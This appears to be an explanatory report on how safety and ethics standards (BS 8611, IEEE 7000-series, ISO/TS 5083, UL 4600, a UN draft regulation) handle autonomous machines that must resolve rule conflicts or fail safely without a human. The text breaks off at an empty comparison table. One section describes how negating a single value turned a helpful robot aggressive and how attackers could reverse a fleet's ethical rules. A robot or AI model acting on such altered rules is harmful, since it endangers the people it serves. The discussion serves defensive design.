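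The untested abilities are harder to deal with because nobody has a complete list. No requirement tells a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, since any pilot would notice. Fisher and colleagues also cite a flight on which an engine explosion triggered many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Software that handled each alert separately might have followed every procedure correctly and missed the explosion.

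The drone's pilot needs to understand how regulators rank their own rules. The researchers call this understanding ethical normalisation and list it among the qualities that licensing might assess. Regulators may therefore have considered this ability, but as part of the pilot's training and not as a requirement on the drone.

An autonomous system cannot always resolve a conflict by copying a good professional, because countries disagree about when a professional may break a rule. When Fisher and colleagues wrote, German law did not allow drivers to exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, on the argument that nobody should endanger one person to save another. Licensing requirements reflect what regulators expect of people, so they give no guidance on questions that regulators have left open.

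### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Example from aviation | In the failing drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Fast responses to the surroundings | Autopilot | Keeps the drone level as power drops |
| Rules | Explicit rules for normal situations | Rules of the air | Keeps it inside the boundary |
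| Principles | Abstract principles, often with priorities between them | Airmanship | Puts the crowd ahead of the boundary |

The principles layer does not prescribe any particular behaviour. The system uses it only in exceptional situations, when it must decide whether to break a rule.

Many machines can do without a principles layer. A robot vacuum cleaner that jams or overheats can switch off. An automated trading system might benefit from principles for a market crash, but Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone would use them, because trading is too fast. Trains without staff on board would need a principles layer, because many unusual situations can arise on a railway and no employee is there to deal with them.

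The framework shows where in the software a decision belongs, but Fisher and colleagues expressly leave aside what makes a decision good. They do say that developers would have to establish which rules matter more than others, which are absolute, and what reasons justify breaking the rest. In one of their examples, a falling drone can hit either a pile of rubbish or the car parked next to it, and should hit the rubbish because the damage costs less. They suggest that harming a person could count as worse than any outcome in which nobody is hurt.

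That ranking is sensible when outcomes are certain but gives odd results for small risks. Suppose the drone can reach a warehouse roof, where it would certainly do £50,000 of damage, or a field, where it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a walker. If any risk to a person outranks any damage to property, the drone has to hit the roof. Most people would probably choose the field. If the designer put a price on injury instead, the drone would choose the field unless that price was more than £50 billion. But someone would have to set the price in advance, because the drone cannot set it while falling.

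### Ethical hazards in BS 8611

BS 8611, the British guide to ethical robot design, fills a gap in the safety standards, which concentrate on physical injury. According to *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), for example, ISO 13482 does not appear to cover psychological and emotional safety. BSI published the first edition of BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), on 30 April 2016. According to its catalogue entry, BSI withdrew it on 27 March 2023. The second edition came out the same year.

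The standard defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. Ethical risk is the probability of the harm, based on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. Physical dangers also count as ethical hazards, because a robot that might hit someone can cause fear and stress even if it never hits anyone.

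*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, lists the hazards in the 2016 edition under four headings:

| Heading | Ethical hazards |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust, deception, treating the robot as human, loss of privacy, disrespect for cultural diversity, robot addiction, effects on employment |
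| Application | Misuse, use for unsuitable tasks, dehumanised users or operators, a robot's misplaced trust in a person, self-learning systems exceeding their remit |
| Commercial and financial | Legal responsibility and authority, employment, equality of access, learning by autonomous robots, informed consent, informed command |
| Environmental | Effects of the robot and its parts, effects of its operation |

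None of these is a conflict between rules, though "informed command" and "exceeding their remit" come closest because both concern what a robot may do and who may command it.

*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) cites BS 8611 as an example of a standard that sets out guidelines rather than explicit requirements. According to *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on the trade site MachineBuilding.net, the foreword to the 2016 edition also rules out claims of compliance, so a manufacturer can follow the guide but cannot advertise a robot as conforming to it.

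### Ethical risk assessment in practice

The procedure closely follows ordinary risk assessment. Designers identify hazards, judge the risks and then reduce them. They should first try to remove a hazard through design, and use safeguards where that is impracticable. The remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) applied the method to an imaginary teddy bear with cameras, a chatbot and an internet connection. The bear tells stories and sings, and parents can watch, listen and speak through it remotely. The researchers rated each risk as high, medium or low. For the medium risk that a child plays obsessively, they proposed having the bear announce that it needs to sleep. They recommended removing the child-minding function because of the high risk that parents come to rely on the bear as a child minder.

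The bear's design also involves a conflict between privacy and accountability. Winfield and Winkle want a data logger inside the bear, because nobody could properly investigate an accident without a record of the robot's actions. But the logger also stores information about a child at home, and loss of privacy is another hazard on their list. They propose storing only the last few hours of data, and only inside the bear. This compromise is reasonable, and they reached it during the design, when they had time to think, so the bear does not have to make this trade-off while a child is talking to it.

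In *RoboTED*, a blog post about the same case, Winfield (2020) considers ethical risk assessment one of the most powerful tools available to a responsible roboticist. He is not a neutral judge, because he belonged to the BSI working group that drafted BS 8611. But he and Winkle also acknowledge that the assessment is subjective, that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust, and that the standard's list of hazards is not exhaustive. They added five hazards in their own case, including weak security and the lack of data logs.

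*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique from chemical safety to find more hazards. Participants apply a guide word such as "more", "late" or "opposite" to one of the robot's functions and ask what would happen if the robot departed from the user's expectations in that way. In a trial using a care robot that offers to call a relative when the user looks lonely, they found hazards missing from BS 8611. One was erosion of confidence, in which a contented person begins to think they must be lonely because the robot keeps suggesting it. The five participants were the paper's authors, so the trial shows that the method can identify new hazards but not how well it works for other groups.

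### The human operator as a benchmark

Under the 2016 edition's general limit on acceptable risk, a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. This benchmark brings into a standard the human professional whose absence Fisher and colleagues note. For example, the drone fails the comparison if it would hit the crowd when a competent pilot would avoid it.

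The result depends on what counts as the "same action". Suppose that one crash in 25 presents the geofence conflict. The human pilot always crosses the boundary and hurts nobody, while the autonomous drone always stays inside and hurts someone. Of all other crashes, one in ten hurts someone whoever is flying. The autonomous drone crashes much less often:

| Per million flights (invented figures) | Human pilot | Autonomous drone |
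|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 50 | 10 |
| Geofence conflicts | 2 | 0.4 |
| Conflicts in which someone is hurt | 0 | 0.4 |
| Other crashes in which someone is hurt | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Total crashes in which someone is hurt | 4.8 | 1.36 |

The drone easily passes if the action is the whole flight, even though it makes the wrong choice in every conflict, but it fails if the action is choosing where to come down. Comparing whole flights is better for deciding whether to allow the drone at all, since the drone would hurt fewer people. But passing that comparison is a poor reason to leave the geofence problem alone when one more line in the specification could fix it. Designers who use the benchmark should therefore make both comparisons.

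The benchmark also does not specify how capable the human operator is. A tired novice would be easier to match than an experienced pilot, and people may disagree about what either should do. The 2016 edition recognises a related problem in its clause on verification and validation, which covers checking a robot against its specification and against users' needs. A precise ethical specification may be hard to obtain, and validating a robot's ethics could produce different results with different users.

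### Robots that learn

A design-time assessment can go out of date if the robot keeps learning. The 2016 edition sorts learning into three classes: environmental, performance enhancement and strategy. The names suggest examples such as learning the layout of a house, learning to grip cups faster, and learning a new way to do a job. Strategy learning matters most for conflicts because a robot could learn to trade one goal against another in a way its designers never considered.

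Two identical robots may learn different things and come to pose different risks, so designers and operators should have an easy way to identify such changes in each robot. But identifying a change does not show whether it is acceptable. The 2021 white paper recommends repeating the whole ethical analysis whenever the context changes, including the users or the software. For a robot that learns every day, someone has to decide how much learning counts as a change. Otherwise the team would have to repeat the analysis continuously or would never repeat it.

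### Human control and conflicts in BS 8611

Under BS 8611, a human must always be responsible for a robot's behaviour, as IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe* reported. This does not require that a human always be able to intervene, since a manufacturer can be responsible for a drone's crash even if nobody could take over the controls, just as it can be responsible for a brake that fails.

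The 2016 table of hazards in BS 8611 includes a robot's inappropriate "trust" of a human, which carries the risk of malign or inadequate human control. Designers should give the robot a model of appropriate human control and make sure it can reach a safe state with respect to its other tasks. For example, a care robot might refuse a visitor's instruction to lock a resident in a room. BS 8611 therefore does not assume that human control is always good, and the robot's design has to provide a fallback when it is not.

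Menon and colleagues match some of their findings to hazards in BS 8611 called "loss of human control" and "loss of human autonomy". They applied the first to a user in their trial who could not concentrate because the robot kept interrupting, although the name sounds like an operator who cannot stop a machine. They applied the second to a user who no longer set up video calls without the robot's help. Neither name appears in the white paper's list of the 2016 hazards, so they may be additions from 2023.

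The 2016 edition comes closest to resolving conflicts during operation when it discusses an "ethical verification system", which monitors the ethical outcomes of the robot's actions independently of the main controls. A robot could have several of these systems, such as one for privacy and another for environmental effects. As the article on MachineBuilding.net points out, conflicts between them then "have to be managed somehow".

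Suppose a care robot hears a thump from the bathroom. A privacy monitor would keep its camera out, while a safety monitor would send it in to check whether someone has fallen. The standard calls for designers to assess both hazards but includes no method for the robot to choose between them. The design team has to provide that method or prevent the conflict, perhaps by having the robot call through the door first.

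### What changed in 2023

According to BSI (2023), the second edition updates the hazard table and Clauses 5 and 7 to help users better identify ethical risks. In the 2016 edition, those clauses contained the ethical guidelines and the material on verification and validation. BSI's public summary does not describe the changes. The human benchmark and the advice on learning robots were in Clause 4, outside the hazard table, so they probably remain. The ethical verification system was in Clause 7, so it may have changed.

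BSI opened the revision because new types of robot had appeared since 2016, with new ethical issues. Its proposal, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, warned that the suggested mitigations might not be sufficient for all scenarios. According to its scope clause, the published edition, *Robots and robotic devices*, gives guidance on addressing the hazards "where possible" and is intended primarily for designers and managers. They make decisions before a robot meets a conflict, and nothing in BSI's description of the revision suggests that the new edition gives the robot a way to resolve one.

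### The IEEE standards

IEEE began its own series of standards on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. Three standards in the series directly address conflicts between rules or goals, while IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe mechanisms.

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process for engineers to follow from a system's initiation through analysis to design. A team using it identifies values with the people concerned, ranks them and turns them into requirements. For the drone, a team might rank the safety of people on the ground above respect for the boundary and then write a requirement for emergency landings. People settle the conflict, and the drone carries out their decision. The standard does not supply the ranking, so two teams could follow it and build drones that behave differently.

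IEEE 7001, also from 2021, covers transparency. Winfield led the work on this standard. His slides on the draft, *Ethical Standards in robotics and AI* (2019), call a system transparent if people can discover why it behaved in a certain way. Different people need different explanations, so the slides distinguish users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A user might want to ask a robot why it just did something and get an answer in plain language. An investigator needs details of the events before an accident and of the system's internal decisions.

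*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes how the standard sets measurable levels of transparency for each of five groups. Developers can use these levels to specify a new system or assess an existing one. This is a clear improvement on a general call for a "high level of transparency", which Fisher and colleagues consider impossible to certify.

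Transparency matters when rules or goals conflict because the same action can have different causes. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because its software has determined that this is the best way to avoid an accident. The first car needs a corrected map, while the second raises the question of whether a car should ever speed to avoid an accident. After the drone crash, investigators would want to know whether the drone had failed to detect the crowd or had detected it and given the boundary priority. Their findings would come too late for the people underneath, but could still be used to improve other drones with the same software.

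In Winfield's slides, a higher level of transparency would let users ask what the robot would do in a hypothetical situation. A drone buyer could then ask about the geofence before the first flight. The answer would help only if it matched what the drone does, which someone would have to test.

IEEE 7007 provides ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define concepts and the relations between them, for teams designing ethically driven robots. A shared vocabulary can prevent conflicts that arise only because teams define a word differently. For example, if the safety team counts fear as harm and the software team counts only injury, they may write incompatible rules without noticing. The vocabulary cannot settle conflicts over what to allow. Even if both teams count fear as harm, they still have to decide how much fear is acceptable.

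| Standard | What people decide | When they decide |
|---|---|---|
| BS 8611 | Which ethical risks exist and how to reduce them | Before operation, with repeat assessments |
| IEEE 7000 | Which values take priority | Before operation |
| IEEE 7007 | What the terms mean | Before operation |
| IEEE 7001 | Whether the system acted for acceptable reasons | Mainly after operation |

None of the four provides for a person to resolve conflicts during operation. The EU's rules on human oversight come closer, but they depend on an overseer having time to act. Chance and colleagues find the same gap on the road, where standards for correct driving exist but ethical standards for driving decisions are absent or only emerging. They suggest that expert groups set priorities for each field where standards are missing, which would also place the decision before operation.

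### Building ethical reasoning into machines

Some researchers want the machine itself to compare the ethical consequences of its options. Winfield calls such robots explicitly ethical. An implicitly ethical robot does no such reasoning, but its designers have tried to minimise the harm it can do.

In a 2018 blog post, Winfield describes a small example that the roboticist Dieter Vanderelst built with two NAO robots. One robot stood in for a human. The other helped this "human" by predicting how several possible actions would turn out for it and choosing the most desirable. After Vanderelst made a very simple change to its logic, the same robot behaved competitively or aggressively towards the "human".

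The change could be so small because helping and harming require the same abilities. A robot has to predict what will hurt someone in order to prevent it. Suppose it scores giving a warning at +2, doing nothing at 0 and blocking the person's path at −3. It chooses the option with the highest score, so it gives the warning. If someone reverses the sign of every score, they become −2, 0 and +3, and the robot blocks the path. In the experiment, too, the only difference between the ethical and aggressive versions was that a single value was negated.

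The experiment shows that a robot can choose helpful actions by predicting their consequences, at least in a simple set-up. It provides little evidence about harder conflicts, because a robot stood in for the person and the robots did not have to weigh one person's interests against another's. A falling drone would also have to estimate who is on the ground, so it could make the wrong choice even with the right priorities.

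### Winfield's objections and the case for explicit rules

Until about 2016, Winfield thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks. After the experiment he was no longer sure, and he gave three reasons.

A dishonest manufacturer could build unethical behaviour into a system to exploit vulnerable users. Winfield sees no technical protection against this, though ethical standards could help and companies might be deterred by fear for their reputations. Users or technicians might also choose dangerous settings, by mistake or on purpose. He would prevent this by not making ethics settings adjustable.

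Winfield worries most about hacking. An attacker who changed the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars could turn the cars into weapons. He accepts that hackers can also attack cars without such rules, but thinks those cars would be much harder to turn into weapons. A small number of rules govern an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour, and an attacker needs to change only those. Encryption would help, but a determined attacker might steal the keys.

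He also considers having the robot check its principles with a secure server and switch them off if the check fails. This fallback could be dangerous in the drone's case, because without its principles the drone would follow the boundary rule and come down on the crowd. An attacker might be able to cause this just by blocking the connection, without altering the principles.

The main counterargument is that leaving out ethical rules does not remove the decision about where the drone comes down. If nobody has written down a priority, the result depends on whichever rule happens to prevail. Winfield does not dispute that designers must reduce ethical harm in every robot, but he objects to storing the priorities in a form that the robot reasons with and an attacker can reverse.

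That same form makes the priorities easier to check. Fisher and colleagues point out that if a system represents its ethical reasoning explicitly, engineers can verify the rules directly. Otherwise, they can only test the system's behavior in scenarios. Researchers have extended model checking, a method that explores every possible state of a mathematical model, to ethical principles. Engineers could check, for example, that the drone never chooses a populated landing place when it has identified an empty one within reach. The proof would be only as accurate as the model, so it would not cover a crowd that the sensors missed.

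A small set of rules may also be easier to protect than a large program. The 2021 white paper recommends pairing components that are hard to analyse with a simpler monitor, perhaps on separate hardware, to guard against faults. Separation could also make an attacker's work harder. If the monitor can only block actions, reversing its rules would not by itself make a car aim at pedestrians, because another component would still have to propose that action. The drone, however, needs permission to do something its ordinary rules forbid, and Winfield fears that an attacker could misuse a component that can grant such permission.

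Engineers can avoid much of this dispute when a conflict is as simple as the geofence one. They can add a fixed rule, "cross the boundary if the only alternative is to land on people", test it, and protect it like other safety software. The drone then needs no general ability to reason about ethics. That ability is worth its security risks only where conflicts are too varied to rank in advance, which is also where engineers will find it hardest to check what the machine would do.

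## What standards require when nobody can take over

A rule that lets the failing drone cross its geofence helps only if enough onboard equipment keeps working after the fault to steer the drone to the empty ground. Designers of older machines could often rely on a person to take over the steering.

### From fail-silent to fail-operational

A fail-silent component detects its own fault and stops producing output. In electric power steering, for example, the controller switches off the motor if it finds that a sensor has failed, and the driver steers with more effort. Switching off is safer than producing wrong output, because a motor that pulls the wheel to one side could send the car into oncoming traffic. The design is also cheap because it needs no spare component.

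All of this depends on the driver. If the steering controller goes silent in a driverless car, the car has no steering, so the steering has to be fail-operational.

Engineers usually achieve this by duplication. They might install two fail-silent computers, each with its own power supply and its own connection to the brakes and steering, so that one can drive if the other goes silent. This design is vulnerable to a faulty computer that keeps sending commands, because comparing the two shows that they disagree but not which one is wrong. Aircraft flight controls often have three or more channels for this reason, so that the majority can outvote a faulty one.

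The surviving computer has to last only until the car has stopped somewhere acceptable. Suppose each computer fails at a rate λ, and the survivor has to work alone for a time t. Either computer can fail first, so the car loses both at a rate of about 2λ × λt. With an invented failure rate of once in 10,000 hours, the results are:

| Time on one computer | Loss of both, per billion hours |
|---|---|
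| 1 minute | 0.3 |
| 30 minutes | 10 |
| 10 hours | 200 |

The ASIL D target for random hardware faults is 10 per billion hours. This car would meet it easily if it stopped within a minute, but would miss it by a factor of 20 if it finished a ten-hour shift before stopping. Stopping promptly therefore lets engineers use fairly ordinary computers.

These figures assume that the computers fail independently. If one failure in a hundred disables both, perhaps through a shared software bug, the car loses both about 1,000 times per billion hours, no matter how quickly it stops when only one fails. Engineers may therefore need a backup with a different design.

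### An automatic fallback, step by step

Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a motorway at 100 km/h when one of its forward sensors fails. The car has to detect the failure, choose a manoeuvre, carry it out and call for help.

The car must detect sensor faults. A dead sensor is easy to detect because its signal disappears, but a dirty one may keep sending plausible images in which distant objects are missing. The car must also detect when it is leaving its operational design domain, for example because fog is thickening, even though nothing has broken.

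Engineers can add monitors that compare the system's behaviour with written requirements while it runs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for a robot arm designed to grasp debris in space. The developers wrote 20 requirements, such as choosing a valid grasping point and avoiding collisions. The monitors could detect faults that the team had introduced deliberately, but this is little evidence that they would detect faults the team had not thought of. The experiments also showed that some requirements that looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

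The right manoeuvre depends on the fault and where the vehicle is. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in its vocabulary for automated vehicles, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and turn on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle might stop immediately if its forward lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, is damaged.

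ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies these manoeuvres and sets out principles for deciding which type a vehicle can perform in a given situation. It gives minimum requirements and test procedures only for the two simplest types, the straight stop, in which the car brakes without following its lane, and the in-lane stop, in which it follows the lane as it brakes.

On a bend, the difference depends heavily on speed. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 96 metres to stop. If it goes straight on a curve with an 800-metre radius, it ends up almost 6 metres to the side of its intended path, in another lane or off the road. From 30 km/h, it would stop within 9 metres and drift about 5 centimetres. A straight stop may therefore suit the shuttle, but the motorway car needs working steering even for the second-simplest manoeuvre in the standard.

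Reaching the hard shoulder requires more of the damaged car than stopping in its lane, since it may have to change lanes. Suppose the chance that another vehicle hits it is 1 in 1,000 if it stops in a live lane and 1 in 10,000 if it stops on the shoulder. Continuing to the shoulder is worthwhile if the extra distance adds less than 9 in 10,000 to the risk of a crash. That may well be true if the car has lost one sensor, but it almost certainly isn't if all the forward sensors are gone. The car therefore has to estimate how well it can still drive before it can select where to stop. It must also detect what is around and beneath it. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

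Definitions of the "minimal risk condition" require less than the name suggests. A post by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term in SAE J3016 ambiguous. In BSI's March 2022 definition, the purpose of the stop is to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss, so a car stopped in a dark motorway lane could qualify if driving on would have been riskier.

Some machines can't make themselves safe by stopping on the spot. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where there is no GPS and the radio signal can drop out. If the signal is lost, the drone has to retrace its path and land safely, without flying too close to the walls or hitting equipment. The worst outcome the team considered was a fire or explosion. The drone therefore can't fail safely without much of its normal navigation. Its developers also analysed dependent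 failures, in which one cause disables several parts at once.

A stationary car with a failed sensor still has passengers to look after and may be blocking traffic. It can contact remote assistance, but a remote adviser cannot replace a sensor or walk a passenger off the carriageway, so someone has to come and collect the car. The person's job is now to clear up after a successful stop rather than to prevent a crash. That job has no ten-second limit, but the risk continues until it is done.

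### ISO/TS 5083 and the people outside the driving system

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), numbered ISO/TS 5083, contains requirements and guidance for designing, testing and operating automated driving systems. It covers level 3 and level 4 features but not level 5. It replaced a technical report from 2020, and ISO is already revising it. It is a technical specification, a type of document that ranks below a full international standard and that ISO uses for subjects that are still developing.

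The document describes an example design that adapts the car's tactical decisions to changes in its capabilities. A car with a weakened sensor might leave larger gaps and stop overtaking well before it has to end the trip.

ISO/TS 5083 is unusually explicit about the assumptions and requirements that developers allocate outside the driving system. Clarifying these was one of the main changes from the 2020 report, and a separate clause now covers them. Its examples are training for users, instructions for first responders, and the organisation that runs a robotaxi service or a level 4 transport service between fixed hubs.

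Suppose a robotaxi's safety argument assumes that its cameras are clean at the start of each day. If the car cannot clean them, depot staff must. The fallback then depends on people who do not drive the car. If a cleaner skips a car before the morning shift, its fallback is weakened hours before anything goes wrong on the road.

Koopman, Kane and Black warned about assumptions of this kind that car makers had left unstated in old controllability ratings. ISO/TS 5083 gives these assumptions their own clause, and another clause covers verifying and confirming the aspects external to the driving system. This is a considerable improvement, because a developer can then train and audit the depot staff who clean the lenses, or replace them with an automatic washer if they prove unreliable.

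"Level 4" describes less independence than it seems to. It means that nobody in the car has to take over, but the automatic fallback may still depend on people outside the car doing their work properly. Two level 4 services could rely on very different numbers of these people, and their safety arguments would then need different evidence.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 is written for vehicles that have no human driver to supervise them or take over. Koopman led the drafting, and UL published the first edition in 2020 and the third in 2023.

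The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the motorway car, part of it might look like this:

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stops acceptably after losing any one forward sensor |
| Supporting claims | It detects the loss quickly; the other sensors cover its path; brakes and steering keep their power |
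| Evidence | Tests with disabled sensors, measured fields of view, analysis of the power supply |
| Challenge | One splash of mud could cover two sensors |

UL 4600 contains long lists of hazards, pitfalls and situations that developers must either consider or justify leaving out as irrelevant. Many concern unstated parts of a driver's job, such as noticing smoke in the cabin or seeing that a passenger's coat is caught in the door. The standard also covers maintenance staff, passengers and other road users, whose behaviour can undermine the developer's safety argument.

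The safety case has to remain true once the cars are on the road, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal a false claim in it. If the safety case assumes one emergency stop per 100,000 km but the fleet makes one every 20,000 km, cars are stopping in traffic five times as often as assumed. The developer then has to fix the cars or revise the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt.

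UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for driving or require particular sensors or backup computers, so it can be applied to designs its drafters never saw. But a persuasive safety case can hide a car's weaknesses, and two companies can argue for different levels of acceptable risk. Much therefore depends on the assessor, who must know enough to notice when the safety case omits a hazard, such as mud splashed on a sensor, and be independent enough to insist that the developer address it. For a vehicle without a driver, UL 4600 is still a better starting point than an ISO 26262 rating, because the developer has to account for everything the driver did, including tasks that don't involve electronics.

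### IEEE 7009 and the scale it promised

IEEE 7009 covers fail-safe design for all kinds of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, so it could apply to the mine drone or a care robot as well as to vehicles. IEEE approved it in May 2024 and published it that July, about seven years after authorising the project (IEEE, 2024). It had originally planned to finish in October 2019. The standard is free to read.

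IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the document that authorised the project, calls for procedures to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely "on a scale from weak to strong", and for instructions on improving systems that perform poorly. A city choosing between two delivery robots could have compared their grades, much as an engineer compares safety integrity levels.

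The scope of the published standard, as given by IEEE (2024), no longer mentions the scale or certification. It keeps the other half of the 2017 wording, a technical baseline of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Wallace, who chairs the working group, describes the result as a requirement-based framework.

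A general scale would have been hard to build. A delivery robot that stops when it fails may deserve a high grade in a warehouse and a low one on a level crossing. Each grade would have to specify the place, the task and the fault, so the scale would no longer be simple. Requirements suit this variety better, because a team can write "clear the crossing before stopping" for one robot and leave it out for another. However, a buyer cannot easily compare two robots whose developers worked to different requirements.

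The published scope does not assign the fallback role to anyone. It describes the standard as a basis for developers, users and regulators to design fail-safe mechanisms, and it covers both fully autonomous systems and semi-autonomous ones, which may have an operator. A developer therefore cannot use the scope to justify either relying on a person or removing one.

The 2017 document shows more clearly what role people were meant to play. It raises the concern that systems may keep operating after a malfunction and harm users, society or the environment. It aims to give developers, installers and operators clear technical criteria for ending failed or compromised operations safely and consistently. This resembles the logic of the stop button and suits a warehouse robot. A fail-safe design for the motorway car must also prevent it from shutting down too early.

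IEEE has since begun an extension that deals more explicitly with intervention. P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, will define capabilities that support interventions when a system behaves anomalously. These capabilities are to form part of a safety management system, the procedures an organisation uses to control risk in daily operation. IEEE approved the project in November 2024 and still listed it as active in January 2026. The "P" marks it as a project, so nobody can apply it as a standard yet.

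IEEE's description of P7009.1 leaves open whether a person or a machine intervenes. According to Wallace, the group behind it searched the literature for terms such as "near miss", "root cause analysis" and "learn from incident", whereas the search for IEEE 7009 used terms such as "detect", "diagnose" and "recover". So the extension may concern the organisation that runs the machine as much as the machine itself. Search terms are weak evidence of what the finished standard will require, though, and the group was still changing them.

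### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers only automated lane keeping with a driver in the seat. The United Nations has now drafted a regulation for automated driving systems in general. It covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and small four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The draft regulation is not yet law. A notice of 30 July 2026 gave it the provisional number 185 and started a six-month period for objections (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. UN News (2026) reported in June that this would take roughly a month, which does not fit the formal procedure. The European Union does not have to wait for the draft, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European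 Commission, 2022) already contains approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles.

The UN draft requires an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News. Manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and the vehicle must record safety-relevant data. The benchmark works well for ordinary driving, since everyone has some idea of how a competent driver approaches a junction. It is less useful for a fallback, because human drivers don't rely on lidar, and a competent driver who suddenly lost much of their sight at 100 km/h would have no established response for a car to match.

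The draft uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for what other standards call a minimal risk condition. The draft's term is arguably more accurate because it doesn't imply that no lower risk was possible. An amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaces an old reference to a "minimal risk manoeuvre" to match this terminology. The same amendment corrects a paragraph on whether someone's gaze is on the area relevant to driving, so the regulation evidently covers some vehicles in which a person's attention matters.

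According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the draft guidance accompanying the rules, the requirements determine when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but leave the process and the end state to the manufacturer. The guidance expects the vehicle to come to a full stop with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights on too. Its examples include stopping in the lane or on the shoulder, leaving the highway, and driving to the nearest parking space. Stopping in the lane or on the shoulder needs little more than brakes and some steering, while reaching a parking space may require the car to drive for several more minutes in town.

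This freedom is sensible in a regulation that covers both shuttles and heavy lorries, but it becomes a problem when nobody checks how safely the vehicles stop. Manufacturers must report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed to. But SAE observed in an April 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that this requirement does not apply if the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. It also does not apply if the vehicle comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. A fleet whose cars regularly stopped on tram tracks could therefore have no failures of this kind to report.

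The experts had also not fully explored how the fallback might differ between the draft's two categories of vehicle, ADSF-1 and ADSF-2, according to another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs. That proposal recommends removing an explanation of the subject until the next phase of work. The guidance was still a draft due for discussion in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

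The parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries that use a different UN agreement and turn the rules into national law themselves. It is structured like UL 4600. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must have a safety management system, present a safety case for the entire driving task and monitor their vehicles after sale. A proposed amendment, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require them to describe how a feature responds to failures, including through fallback operation, redundancy, diversity of systems or the removal of automated functions. Removing a function can be a good response if the car loses only the ability to change lanes and keeps driving, but a car that can no longer drive itself at all still needs a driver or a safe stop.

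### How metros did without a driver

Driverless metros have carried passengers since the 1980s. IEC 62267, the international safety standard for automated urban rail, dates from 2009. It covers trains that run with an attendant but no driver, and trains that run with no staff on board. It sets the safety requirements needed to compensate for the missing driver or attendant.

The method is to list what the driver did and assign every item to something or someone else. On an unattended train, a typical allocation looks like this:

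| Driver's task | Who or what does it instead |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe speed and distance | Signalling and train control equipment |
| Watch for people on the track | Fences and platform doors, or sensors that detect intruders |
| Check the doors before leaving | Door sensors |
| Notice smoke or a derailment | Detectors, with staff in the control room |
| Calm passengers and lead them out | Control room staff by intercom, then staff sent to the train |

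Fisher and colleagues want developers to do the same for other autonomous systems, starting from what a licensed professional does. The list was easier to write for railways because the standard applies to trains on an exclusive guideway. A fence keeps out everyone else, including cyclists and delivery vans, so most of the judgement that a road driver needs is unnecessary.

The closed track also makes stopping safe in most cases. If a train stops between stations, the signalling system keeps the next train away from it. A car that stops in a motorway lane instead depends on every driver behind it to brake.

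But even a metro train sometimes has to keep moving. If it catches fire in a tunnel, it is usually safer to continue to the next station, where passengers can get out and firefighters can get in. The traction and control equipment may therefore have to work for another minute or two after the fire starts. This is fail-operational design again, but with only one possible direction of travel and a known distance to the next platform.

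Unattended trains still depend on staff, who watch several trains from the control room, answer the intercom and walk down the tunnel when a train cannot move. The operator knows how far these staff are from the trains and can use that to decide how many should be on duty. To protect the track, many cities use platform doors, while Nuremberg's driverless lines use sensors that detect a person who falls from the platform.

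Most of this is not possible on roads. An operational design domain can restrict a car to one district in dry weather, but it cannot stop a child from running out between parked cars. Quarries, ports and some warehouses are more like the metro because the owner controls who enters. There, a better barrier may improve safety more than better software. Where access is open, the machine itself has to judge how to respond to people and obstacles that a barrier would have kept out.

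### The standards compared

| Standard | Autonomy covered | Person still assumed | Final safe condition |
|---|---|---|---|
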